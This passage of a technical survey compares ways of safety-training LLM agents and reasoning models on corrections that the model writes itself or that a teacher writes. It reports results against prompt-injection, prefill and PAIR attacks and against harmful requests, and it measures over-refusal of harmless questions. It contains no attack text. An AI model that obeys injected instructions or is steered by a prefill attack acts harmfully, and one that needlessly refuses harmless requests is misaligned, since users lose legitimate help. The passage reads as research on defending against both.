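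| Training data | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| The failed runs themselves | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| One random repair per failure | 64.2% | 25.8% | 32.8% |
| Repairs without verifier filtering | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Selected repairs, fine-tuning only | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% |
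| Selected repairs, both stages (FATE) | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Training on the failed runs made the agent slightly worse on every measure. Training on unfiltered repairs, though they were noisy, gave 70% of FATE's reduction in attack success and 74% of its reduction in harmful compliance. It gave only 57% of FATE's gain in completed tasks, probably because many unfiltered repairs are safe but not useful.

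Fine-tuning on selected repairs gave around 90% of the total gain on each measure, so the reinforcement learning stage added relatively little. FATE is therefore more informative about correction data than its use of reinforcement learning might suggest.

The filter helps only when it has more than one repair per failure to choose from. With one repair, attack success was 63.8%, no better than with a random choice. It fell to 60.4% with two repairs, 56.8% with four, 54.0% with eight and 53.2% with sixteen. A filter with a single candidate can only accept or discard it, and it will tend to discard repairs of difficult failures. Filtered resampling has the same imbalance, though the repair prompt should reduce it here by making good attempts more common.

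Raising the minimum scores used for filtering lowered attack success to 51.8%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed to 33.4%, even though one of the raised minimums was for utility. Yin and colleagues suggest that strict minimums reduce the variety of the training data.

Some of these figures may be unreliable. The row for unfiltered repairs is identical on every measure to a later test in which the verifier made a quarter of its usual number of calls. The two conditions are different, so the match may be a copying error. The appendix also describes what should happen in several of the sensitivity tests, under the heading "Expected trend", and leaves the reader to check the numbers.

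### Would a stronger model write better repairs?

One baseline in the paper's appendix trains Qwen3-8B on repairs written by a stronger model, while FATE uses the agent's own repairs. Attacks succeeded 56.8% of the time against the baseline, compared with 54.0% for FATE. The baseline agent completed 34.4% of attacked tasks, compared with 39.2% for FATE, and obeyed 17.2% of harmful requests, compared with 12.5%. From these results, the agent's own repairs seem to be the better training data.

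However, Yin and colleagues don't name the stronger model, and they don't say whether its repairs went through the same selection or whether the reinforcement learning stage followed. They do say that all comparable methods used the same development tasks, training budget and number of verifier calls, which suggests some filtering, but it isn't clear that this covers the teacher baseline. The right comparison depends on the missing details:

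| If the teacher's repairs had | The matching self-repair result is | Attacks that succeed, teacher / self | Tasks completed, teacher / self | Harmful requests obeyed, teacher / self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering and no reinforcement learning | Unfiltered repairs | 56.8% / 62.1% | 34.4% / 28.1% | 17.2% / 28.1% |
| Filtering but no reinforcement learning | Selected repairs, fine-tuning only | 56.8% / 57.2% | 34.4% / 36.1% | 17.2% / 17.2% |
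| Filtering and reinforcement learning | FATE | 56.8% / 54.0% | 34.4% / 39.2% | 17.2% / 12.5% |

The teacher is clearly better in the first case, the teacher and the agent are about equal in the second, and the agent's own writing has an advantage only in the third. Even then, the agent would write all the repairs in the reinforcement learning stage, so the two conditions would differ only in the fine-tuning data.

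The differences may also be small in absolute terms. The paper doesn't give the number of held-out tasks, but nearly all its AgentHarm percentages are multiples of 1/64, which would fit a test of 64 requests. If so, the gap between 17.2% and 12.5% is three requests. The paper averages the results over three training runs but doesn't report the spread for these comparisons.

So the baseline doesn't show that closeness to the agent made the repairs better. A strong teacher may write repairs that are correct more often but less familiar to the agent, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. To separate them, a study would have to give the agent and the teacher the same failures, filter both sets of repairs to the same quality, and measure how unlikely the agent would be to produce each repair. Yin and colleagues report no measure of the repairs' distance from the agent.

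### What "on-policy" means here

Yin and colleagues call FATE on-policy because the agent produces both the failures and the repairs. This use of the term doesn't indicate how likely the agent would be to write the same text in deployment, where it has no repair prompt. The repair prompt stays in place during both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The paper proves that, among distributions confined to the Pareto front, FATE's target distribution is the best trade-off between a high combined score and a low KL divergence from the agent reading the repair prompt. Choosing one of eight samples can make any repair at most eight times as likely as before, so this divergence is at most $\log 8$, or 2.08 nats, for a whole run, as long as every failure has an acceptable repair. There is no such limit on the distance from the agent that sees only the task. The least-KL result for safe outputs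 concerns a single fixed prompt, so it doesn't apply to FATE.

As with a removed instruction, the agent may often make the right decision under the repair prompt but rarely under the ordinary one. If it already ignores the footer fairly often when it can see the diagnosis, fine-tuning under the repair prompt changes that decision only slightly. This may do little damage to other abilities, but it changes ordinary behavior only if the training generalizes to the ordinary prompt.

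The held-out results suggest that it carries over, since the trained agent did better on tasks it had never failed before, but they don't show how efficiently. Yin and colleagues could have tested this by training a second agent on the same repairs with only the task in the prompt. The targets would have been more surprising to that agent, but it would have trained under the conditions in which it has to act.

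Mao and colleagues avoid the mismatch in another way. Their method turns evidence from the agent's runs into a safety prompt and a library of written skills, such as procedures for handling a particular tool. The agent has the prompt and a few relevant skills in its context during both training and deployment. It trains on its own successful runs under that guidance, with the loss only on its responses and tool calls, and then continues with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3.5-4B, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, and the refusal rate on AgentHarm rose from 29.0% to 83.8%. However, the agent's safety may depend on text that the developer has to keep supplying.

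*SEED* (2026) describes a third approach, though it aims to improve an agent's abilities rather than its safety. The agent analyzes its finished runs and writes down skills it could have used. These skills change its action probabilities, and training then builds that change into its ordinary behavior. Applied to repairs, this would teach the agent to act as if it had the diagnosis even when it doesn't. It would also bring back the risk of teaching the agent to make decisions that depend on facts it won't have.

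### Correcting one action and removing the reflection

In *SafeAgent*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues have the agent correct one action instead of the whole run, and they remove the advice before training. They call the method AutoSafe in the 2025 version and SafeAgent in the published version (2026).

GPT-4o writes user instructions and simulates the tools, and an agent acts until a GPT-4o evaluator judges an action unsafe. The method keeps the trajectory before that action (the prefix), and the agent tries again from there. If the evaluator rejects the new action, a separate model call, the reflector, explains what was wrong and the agent revises the action. This repeats until an action passes or the attempts run out. The training example consists of the ordinary agent prompt, the prefix and the safe action, but not the reflector's explanation.

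In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to clean up old cache files. The untrained Llama agent immediately runs a recursive delete command on a list of paths that includes a folder called "important_files". The trained agent first lists the contents of the temporary directories.

Zhou and colleagues give the reflector only the instruction, the history and the rejected action, and withhold the list of risks planned for the scenario, so its advice can't rely on facts hidden from the agent. But they give the evaluator that list, so its repeated rejections can still steer the agent towards an action that the visible history doesn't fully justify.

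The table shows the share of scenarios in which the agent acted safely, out of 50 adapted from ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tools. In the middle column, the untrained agent checks its own action before carrying it out.

| Agent | Untrained | Self-check at run time | Trained on corrected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 20% | 44% | 58% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 20% | 46% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 26% | 74% |
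| GLM-4-9B | 36% | 36% | 78% |

The self-check had no effect on GLM's safety and made Qwen slightly less safe, yet both improved greatly after training. This is likely because an outside evaluator decides when an action is safe during data collection, while the agent must decide for itself at run time. As in FATE, how corrections are judged seems to matter at least as much as the agent's ability to write them. On 32 cases from real systems, the trained agents acted safely 59% to 72% of the time, up from 28% to 47% before training.

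GPT-4o also judged the benchmark results, so the agents may have learned its preferences. It agreed moderately with human annotators on safety, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.63 among the annotators themselves. A second judge, GPT-5-chat, gave the trained agents similar scores on a subset of terminal tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the correction is the agent's own. The 2026 appendix describes a reflector that uses the same base model as the agent, but the 2025 version names GPT-4o as the reflector. If GPT-4o wrote the reflections, a stronger model supplied the reasons and the agent supplied only the action. When the researchers used Qwen-72B instead of GPT-4o to build the training data, safety on their own test set rose from 62% to 76% for Llama3.1-8B and from 68% to 70% for Qwen2.5-7B. However, switching models may have changed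 the scenarios as well as the corrections.

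## Resampling from the point of failure with a safety critic

Zhou and colleagues had an agent retry one unsafe action in a simulation that GPT-4o generated during the run. *SafeBranch* (August 2026) does something similar in a household simulator that can return to an earlier state, and it keeps the unsafe action as the rejected option in a preference pair. The trained agent safely completed many more tasks than before, but still fewer than half.

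### From a violation to a preference pair

The tasks come from *IS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 161 chores in simulated homes. The agent is Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that reads images as well as text. At each step it receives the scene, the task and its past actions, and writes one action with a one-sentence reason for it.

The agent collects data by depth-first search. It follows one run until something goes wrong, then goes back to an earlier step and tries a different continuation. Fixed rules from the benchmark detect violations. Some rules apply before an action runs, such as a ban on touching an electrical outlet with wet hands. Others apply to the final state, such as a sink left running. In 608 runs, the rules triggered 853 times, 585 of them at the end of a run.

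GPT-4o then acts as the critic. It uses the scene and the history to write short advice. If the hazard appeared only at the end, it also chooses the step to return to. If the agent forgot a last action, the critic adds a step at the end of the run. If the agent misplaced an object or took a wrong action, the critic goes back to that placement or action. The simulator restores the chosen state, and the agent tries again with the advice in its prompt.

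After the advice is removed from the prompt, the old and new actions form a preference pair. GPT-4o also judges the pairs. It accepts a pair if the visible history justifies the new action, the action resolves the violation, and the agent can carry it out without losing progress. The researchers then review the accepted pairs. Of the 753 extracted pairs, 633 remained, including 475 from training tasks.

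In one example, the agent has to clean a dusty electric fan with water and a paper towel. It turns on the sink, wets the towel and proposes to wipe the fan, which is still running. A fire-hazard rule triggers before the action runs. The critic advises turning the fan off first, and the agent does so on its second attempt. It then wipes the fan and declares the task finished, but the sink is still on, so a second rule triggers. The critic classifies this as a forgotten last action, and the agent turns off the sink.

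This run gives two pairs. In the first, turning off the fan is better than wiping it. In the second, turning off the sink is better than declaring the task finished. The second pair's prefix contains the corrected action from the first, so the second pair covers the kind of later state that a single batch of corrected faults leaves out.

The weak point of this procedure is choosing the step to resample from. *DeFA* (2026) tested several ways to find the mistake in a failed run. A baseline that goes through the run step by step found the exact step in only 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%. Those runs were ordinary task failures. The *SafeBranch* critic has an easier task because the type of hazard is already known. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) relies less on a model's judgment because it builds pairs only at steps where a different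 action has been shown to turn the failed run into a success.

### Whose decision is the safe action?

The agent writes the new action itself, but the critic, GPT-4o, must name the corrective action whenever a single one is enough, so GPT-4o largely decides what the agent does. This makes the method closer to a self-rewrite of one action than to filtered resampling.

The researchers added advice because they expected plain resampling to repeat the unsafe behavior. They also fine-tuned the agent on the safe actions before preference training, so that it could take them without advice. Both choices suggest that the safe actions were quite unlikely under the ordinary prompt, although the researchers didn't measure this.

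The paper tests whether the advice should stay in the training prompt. On 32 held-out tasks, agents fine-tuned without the advice completed 21.9% safely, and agents fine-tuned with it completed none safely. With the full method, the safe completion rate was 28.1% without the advice and 13.8% with it. Keeping the advice raised overall task completion from 59.4% to 69.0%, but the extra completions were unsafe. On the fan task, the agent trained with advice went back to wiping the running fan, and in its reasoning it cited "Step Guidance" that was no longer in its prompt.

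Yin and colleagues kept the feedback in the prompt and didn't test removing it. The result here favors removing it, but it may not carry over fully. Advice that names the right action is easy to copy, so the agent can learn to depend on it, while scores on a failed run reveal less about what to do.

*SPROUT* (2026), a method for coding agents, also leaves the advice out of the training data. A reviewer suggests a new direction from some point in a failed run, and the data include the resulting actions.

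### Safety improves, with some loss of task success

The researchers tested the agent on the 32 held-out tasks and on two larger sets of altered tasks. One set adds an unrelated object to the scene, and the other replaces the target object with one of an unfamiliar kind. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed, then the share completed safely.

| Training | Held-out tasks (32) | Extra object (147) | New target object (138) |
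|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% / 3.1% | 89.9% / 5.1% | 80.3% / 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the safe actions | 59.4% / 21.9% | 71.4% / 34.7% | 75.5% / 43.4% |
| DPO on separate safe and unsafe runs | 65.6% / 0.0% | 61.3% / 11.8% | 74.8% / 7.5% |
| The same, using only runs that completed the task | 59.4% / 0.0% | 79.6% / 9.7% | 77.4% / 6.3% |
| *SafeBranch* (fine-tuning, then DPO on branch pairs) | 59.4% / 28.1% | 81.9% / 35.5% | 69.4% / 46.9% |

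The improvement over the untrained agent is large on all three sets. However, the altered tasks are variants of the benchmark's own tasks, so some may closely resemble training tasks.

The benefit of preference training over fine-tuning is much less certain. On the 32 held-out tasks, preference training led by only two, with nine (28.1%) against seven (21.9%). The researchers trained each agent once and chose its best checkpoint on these same tasks. The other *SafeBranch* checkpoints scored between 3.4% and 16.1%, below the best fine-tuned one. On the larger sets, the lead in safe completions is about one task in one set and five in the other. Preference training helped more with the share of individual safety conditions met, which rose from 39.0% to 58.9% with an extra object and from 68.9% to 79.5% with a new target.

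### What the shared prefix and the rollback contribute

The shared prefix seems to matter a lot. DPO on branch pairs without the fine-tuning stage gave eight safe completions on the held-out tasks, while DPO on separate runs, whose prefixes don't cancel in the gradient, gave none. In one case, an agent trained on separate runs put a peach on a dirty plate and stopped. The agent trained on branch pairs wiped the plate first.

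Training on branch pairs didn't require APO-zero, unlike training on the chat revisions of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. When training started from the untrained agent, APO-zero gave seven safe completions and DPO gave eight, a difference too small to rank them. When it started from the fine-tuned agent, APO-zero gave four and DPO gave nine.

In the same amount of time, rollback with the critic's advice produced 5.2 times as many usable pairs as ordinary repeated sampling, which yields a pair only when it happens to produce both a safe and an unsafe action at the same point. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from returning to the right state and how much came from the advice. A third condition, with rollback but no advice, would have separated the two effects.

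Collecting the 633 final pairs took 64.2 GPU-hours and 1,875 calls to GPT-4o, or about six minutes of GPU time and three calls per pair. Training took 2.9 GPU-hours.

### Restoring the environment

A household simulator can save its entire state, but an ordinary computer is harder to restore. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that deleting a command from the agent's history doesn't undo its effect on the disk. Files and running programs also have to be restored to the same point. If only the files are restored, a running program may still refer to files that no longer exist.

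A simple way to return an agent to an earlier state is to copy the files back, restart its programs and repeat its earlier actions. In the *DeltaBox* tests on coding tasks, this took 14.2 seconds per restore. The paper's own system saves only what changed between steps and restores a state in about 2 milliseconds on average. Restore time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for agents that work entirely inside a sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer).

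*Lost in Recovery* (2026) uses replay for agents that operate a computer, resetting the environment and repeating the saved actions up to the chosen step. Replay is safe only from a known starting state, because repeating an action from an uncertain state can duplicate its effects (*Belayer*, 2026). *Belayer*, a recovery system for agent training, also keeps agents from changing anything outside the sandbox, because it can't restore outside systems. A developer who wants failures that involve customers or payments would have to simulate those systems too.

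Checking an action before it runs avoids part of the problem. In the fan example, the first rule triggered before the towel touched the fan, so there was nothing to undo. But more than two thirds of the triggers came at the end of a run, when the harm had already happened in the simulation.

### Hazards that produce no data

Without advice, finding a rare safe action takes many draws. Each draw takes longer when a hazard shows only in the final state, because the agent has to finish the run before the rules can check the result. Advice reduces the number of draws but doesn't always work. In 67 of 743 candidate pairs, the agent repeated the exact action that the rules had just flagged, and the filters removed those pairs.

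A second test in *SafeBranch* used recorded runs from Torres-Fonseca's *SafetyALFRED*, a benchmark of kitchen hazards on which models recognise dangers in questions much better than they deal with them in action. Because the runs were recorded, there was no rollback. The agent was told which category of hazard was present, and its new action was kept if it matched the benchmark's safe answer. If the agent couldn't find the safe action even with this hint, that moment produced no training pair. Of 736 hazardous moments, 367 became training pairs.

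Food spoilage and falls produced none. After training, overall accuracy at hazardous moments rose from 27.4% to 43.8%, but accuracy stayed at 7.9% on spoilage and rose only from 0% to 7.8% on falls.

### How critic errors enter the accepted data

Rare safe actions also make a critic's mistakes more damaging, as in the earlier example of a critic that wrongly passed 2% of unsafe outputs. In general, let $\alpha$ be the probability that a draw is safe, $t$ the probability that the critic accepts a safe draw, and $f$ the probability that it accepts an unsafe one. The unsafe share of the accepted data is

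$$\frac{(1-\alpha)f}{\alpha t+(1-\alpha)f}.$$

Suppose the critic accepts every safe draw and wrongly accepts 5% of the unsafe ones. In 1,000 draws it accepts:

| Probability that a draw is safe | Safe draws accepted | Unsafe draws accepted | Unsafe share of accepted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 83% |

If 5% of draws are safe and the critic is right 95% of the time, about half of the accepted data is unsafe. To bring the unsafe share down to 5%, the critic could accept only about one in 360 unsafe draws.

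More sampling doesn't help, because the number of unsafe samples accepted grows at the same rate as the number of safe ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this argument for code that has to pass unit tests, and note that the same problem limits training data collected this way. They found that a larger share of the programs that passed were wrong when the model was weaker.

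Asking the critic several times helps only if its errors vary randomly between calls. If the critic has a 5% chance of accepting any given unsafe draw on each call, a majority vote over three calls lowers that chance to 0.7% and the unsafe share of accepted draws from 49% to 12%. If it always accepts the same 5% of unsafe draws, voting changes nothing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats repeated calls on the same output as dependent, and shows that extra calls can make results worse when most wrong answers are accepted by most judges.

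In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed the effect in mathematics. Human experts checked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. For problems where two attempts were enough to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted ones were wrong. This rose to 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts and 49% for those that needed five to eight.

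In another experiment, the correct answer was replaced with 0 in 20% of the training problems. The model found a solution matching the false answer in 28.1% of cases with sixteen attempts per problem, compared with 4.3% with two.

Their remedy resembles *SafeBranch*. The model makes two attempts and, if both fail, corrects one while seeing the right answer. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 22.2% on five tests after this training, and 20.7% after training on the best of sixteen attempts. But two attempts without correction gave 21.7%, a difference within the variation between runs. The trained model also diverged from the original by nearly the same amount with and without correction (0.0029 and 0.0031), compared with 0.0071 for sixteen attempts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from not making many attempts to find a rare success.

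A critic that gives advice can introduce errors by recommending them to the agent, whereas a critic that only filters can just miss errors the agent has already made. In *SafeBranch*, GPT-4o both advises the agent and judges the result, so it may approve its own bad advice. The fixed rules and the researchers' review reduce this risk, and in a manual check of 100 pairs, the judge's decisions matched people's 93% of the time. However, the judging criteria cover only whether the new action resolves the original violation, not whether it creates a new hazard.

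The filters removed only 110 of the 743 candidates, so at least 25 of the 135 branches that ran into the same multi-step hazard again are among the final 633 pairs. The new action in these pairs may still be right, since a later step could have brought the hazard back, but it is labeled as the safe choice either way.

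## Safety data written by the model itself or by a teacher, in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Studies of these models test most directly whether safety data should come from the model itself or from a teacher. They use single-turn harmful questions without tools, so they have the same limits as the chat studies. They also measure a side effect that any correction could have. Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at mathematics, science or code, which researchers call the safety tax.

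### Refusals sampled from the frozen model

Lee and colleagues hypothesise that a model can often recognise a harmful request even when it complies. Their method, ThinkSafe, uses the questions in SafeChain, a public safety dataset. It adds "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." before each harmful question and leaves harmless questions unchanged. A frozen copy of the model then writes its reasoning and an answer to each question. Because this copy doesn't change during training, the developer samples only once. Llama-Guard-3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, removes the unsafe ones, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction.

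This method is filtered resampling with an instruction that is later removed, and using the instruction means far fewer samples are needed. When the models were given the instruction, Llama-Guard-3 rejected less than 5% of the answers that Qwen3 models (a family of open reasoning models) gave to harmful questions, and about 13% of those from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model from another family. Sampling without the instruction under the five-out-of-five rule left Qwen3-8B no safer than before, though a looser rule might have worked better.

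### When self-written data are closer than a teacher's

The instruction adds at most $\log(1+V)$ of extra divergence, where $V$ measures how unevenly it raises the probabilities of safe answers. As before, $w$ is an answer's probability with the instruction divided by its probability without it. If $m$ is the average of $w$ over the model's own safe answers, then the instruction multiplies each answer's probability among safe answers by $w/m$. The extra divergence, $H$, is the average of $\log(w/m)$ over the steered answers. Because the logarithm is concave, $H$ can't exceed the logarithm of the average of $w/m$ over those same answers, and that average equals $1+V$.

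Lee and colleagues then compare this with a teacher whose answers pass the same filter. Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful questions, and let $G_b$ and $G_h$ be the teacher's extra divergence on harmless and harmful questions. Both methods pay the unavoidable cost of restricting the model to safe answers, so it cancels:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{teacher}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{self}}=(1-\lambda)G_b+\lambda(G_h-H).$$

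The self-written data are closer on average whenever this is positive. Replacing $H$ with its bound gives a condition that guarantees it:

$$(1-\lambda)G_b+\lambda G_h>\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1+V)].$$

Suppose half the questions are harmful, and the teacher's extra divergence is 40 nats on harmless questions and 10 on harmful ones. The self-written data are closer on average as long as the instruction adds less than 50 nats to each refusal. They can therefore be closer on average even when their refusals, which are the part that corrects the model, are several times further away than the teacher's, because the advantage then comes entirely from the harmless answers.

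The paper reports the perplexity of each safety dataset under the original model but doesn't estimate these divergences. For Qwen3-1.7B, the perplexity was 1.55 (0.44 nats per token) for ThinkSafe and 7.35 (1.99 nats per token) for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 selected answers from a larger teacher. Some of the gap probably comes from the sampling settings, because ThinkSafe samples at a temperature of 0.6 and cuts off the least likely tokens, which makes any model's text more predictable.

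### Scores against teacher-written data

In the table, the number before each slash is a safety average, where lower is better. It is the mean of the harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks and the refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The number after the slash is average accuracy on four math and science tests.

| Model | Before training | SafeChain's teacher answers | STAR-1's teacher answers | ThinkSafe |
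|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.22 / 44.95 | 45.27 / 39.86 | 41.92 / 41.69 | 29.65 / 43.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.27 / 64.87 | 37.58 / 60.93 | 25.61 / 65.02 | 17.38 / 64.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 / 74.47 | 31.64 / 73.93 | 20.36 / 74.62 | 5.05 / 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 / 76.08 | 29.44 / 78.68 | 15.44 / 78.59 | 4.50 / 78.42 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.24 / 53.77 | 45.83 / 53.54 | 47.66 / 52.20 | 42.20 / 57.30 |
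| R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 / 69.18 | 37.97 / 69.30 | 38.02 / 68.19 | 29.46 / 69.61 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.11 / 67.68 | 33.73 / 64.07 | 13.59 / 64.51 | 19.09 / 67.57 |

Averaged over the seven models, reasoning scores fell by 1.5 points with SafeChain and 0.9 with STAR-1, and rose by 1.1 with ThinkSafe. Teacher data lowered scores by up to 5 points on some models and raised them on others. On Qwen3-8B, every trained version beat the original, so the gain there can't be due to who wrote the text.

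The safety comparison is less informative about closeness than it looks, because SafeChain's answers are poor safety data for some of these models. On one benchmark, training on them raised Qwen3-8B's harmful-answer rate from 4.5% to 39.0%. The datasets also range in size from 1,000 to 40,000 answers, and Lee and colleagues kept each one's original training schedule. STAR-1 beat ThinkSafe on safety for R1-Distill-8B, but its reasoning score was about 3 points lower. Llama-Guard-3 both filtered ThinkSafe's data and judged whether the models' answers were harmful. Filtering with a different classifier gave nearly the same scores, but Llama-Guard-3 was still the judge.

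### The same instruction with a different writer

Swapping the writers is a better control. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each write a dataset using the same questions, instruction and filter, then trained each model on the other's dataset. FATE's teacher baseline is not matched in this way.

Training R1-Distill-1.5B on data from Qwen3-1.7B improved its safety average by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 for its own data, but made its reasoning worse. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning when trained on R1-Distill-1.5B's data. If that loss is relative to the untrained model, Qwen ended up at about 42%, well below R1-Distill-1.5B's 54%, so imitating a weaker reasoner can't explain the whole loss. A similar swap between Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-7B improved the R1 model's safety by 25.3 points, compared with 14.3 for its own data, and again both models lost reasoning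 ability.

This is the clearest evidence in the paper that training on text from another model damages reasoning, even when the other model is about the same size. It also shows that less familiar data can improve safety more, since the R1 models became safer after training on the other model's data than after training on their own.

Using safety data written by the model itself isn't enough to prevent damage either. Deleting the chain of thought from the refusals, while keeping it in the harmless answers, lowered Qwen3-4B's reasoning score from 77.2% to 57.8%. R1-Distill-8B's safety average, where lower is safer, rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. The effect varied, and Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer. Still, shortening an agent's correction to a bare refusal may do more harm than leaving the reasoning in.

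### Training on answers as the model changes

ThinkSafe's dataset is fixed, so it becomes less on-policy as training changes the model. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B with two methods that sample new answers throughout training. GRPO, like FATE's second stage, is reinforcement learning that favours the better answers in a group, judged here mainly by the guard's safety score. On-policy self-distillation compares the model's token probabilities with those of a frozen copy that can see the refusal instruction.

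| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.65% | 43.97% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

The KL variant uses the same kind of fixed data, but on harmless answers it trains the model to match the original model's full probability distribution at each token instead of just raising the probability of the token in the text. This change alone recovered most of the online methods' reasoning advantage.

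On-policy self-distillation is the basis of OPSA (May 2026), from Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The model answers a question $x$ without any instruction. A frozen copy reads the same question with a safety instruction $c$, together with the answer so far, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In its simplest form, the loss for an answer $y$ is

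$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),\qquad y\sim p(\cdot\mid x).$$

The main experiments average this with the reverse divergence. The frozen copy never generates an answer, and the method has no filter. The method resembles DAgger with tokens as the steps, since the learner's outputs determine the situations and the teacher labels each one. Here, though, the teacher is the same model with better information. For an agent, the answer would include real actions, so the developer would have to let the agent act unsafely in a sandbox during training.

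The quality of this supervision depends on the refusal instruction. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidates and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. On Qwen3-0.6B, a weak candidate did this for 11% of questions and the best for 77.5%. In small-scale training, the weak instruction led to a safety score of 64.2 and the best to 84.4. The paper's appendix shows refusals on one harmless test set rising from 0.3% to 23.5%, although the paper reports no matching rise in over-refusal.

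### What the gains of 8.85 and 5.49 points measure

Fu and colleagues trained on all three kinds of data, using questions from SafeChain, and this time updated every weight in the model. Their safety score doesn't include reasoning and is 100% minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusing harmless questions. Each cell below gives the safety score, then average accuracy on five reasoning and coding tests. Higher is better for both.

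| Model | Before training | SafeChain's teacher answers | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.78 / 51.72 | 71.00 / 39.05 | 82.69 / 44.32 | 88.18 / 47.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.42 / 71.42 | 75.18 / 66.31 | 89.85 / 67.78 | 92.90 / 72.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.28 / 84.04 | 79.29 / 84.26 | 96.08 / 83.31 | 96.38 / 86.58 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.76 / 61.23 | 68.34 / 59.80 | 69.23 / 57.61 | 78.08 / 60.94 |
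| R1-Distill-8B | 66.98 / 73.00 | 78.90 / 69.52 | 90.80 / 71.06 | 93.12 / 71.76 |

OPSA's largest gains over ThinkSafe are 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B. About two thirds of the gain on R1-Distill-1.5B comes from fewer harmful answers, and about 60% of the gain on Qwen3-0.6B comes from fewer needless refusals. The gain from fewer refusals may have little to do with on-policy training, because for harmless questions OPSA gives its frozen copy a second instruction that forbids refusing, while ThinkSafe adds no instruction.

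Across the five models, reasoning scores fell by an average of 4.5 points with the teacher's answers, 3.5 with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA. So having the model write its own fixed data reduced the loss by about one point, and switching to OPSA reduced it by about three more. On two models, though, scores fell less with the teacher's answers than with ThinkSafe.

ThinkSafe preserved reasoning much better in its own paper than in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. Qwen3-0.6B's score on the MATH-500 test fell from 71.7% to 70.7% in the ThinkSafe paper, but from 75.7% to 62.3% in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Training on SafeChain's teacher-written answers lowered the score to 62.4% and 61.4%, respectively. In the ThinkSafe paper, Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, while Fu and colleagues trained all the weights. When all the weights were trained, self-written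 text preserved this model's math performance hardly better than teacher-written text, and Qwen3-1.7B shows the same pattern. The benefit of self-written text may therefore depend on how much of the model the developer trains.

### Most of the correction falls on the first few tokens

To see where the safety instruction matters, Fu and colleagues took 500 answers that the untrained Qwen3-0.6B gave to harmful questions. At each token, they measured the divergence between the model with and without the instruction. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and had faded by about the 30th. It was especially high at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks that begin a structured document.

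OPSA's updates concentrate on those tokens because its loss is nearly zero wherever the two distributions agree. ThinkSafe raises the probability of every token in a refusal without giving the early ones extra weight, and after training it was still far from the instructed model in the opening tokens. But this comparison favours OPSA by design, because OPSA trains the model to match the instructed model's distribution, which is also the reference for the comparison.

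Attacks that supply the opening words of a compliant answer are a more independent test. They succeeded 14.3% of the time against ThinkSafe and 3.6% against OPSA on R1-Distill-1.5B, and OPSA did better on all five models. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its request in response to the model's answers, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five.

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that early tokens are important. It applied on-policy self-distillation to Qwen3-1.7B, with answers cut off at different lengths. Before this training, the model answered 54.4% of harmful questions safely. Training on only the first 32 tokens of each answer raised this to 80.3%. Training on up to 512 tokens gave 85.1%, and training on up to 1,024 gave 82.8%.

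An agent may make its decision partway through a run. In the disk-space run, the agent lists files and checks sizes before it decides what to do with the backups, so the opening words would be the same whether or not it went on to delete them. The reason to expect that a few tokens determine the outcome also applies to agents, but a developer would have to find those tokens.

### Training on selected tokens only

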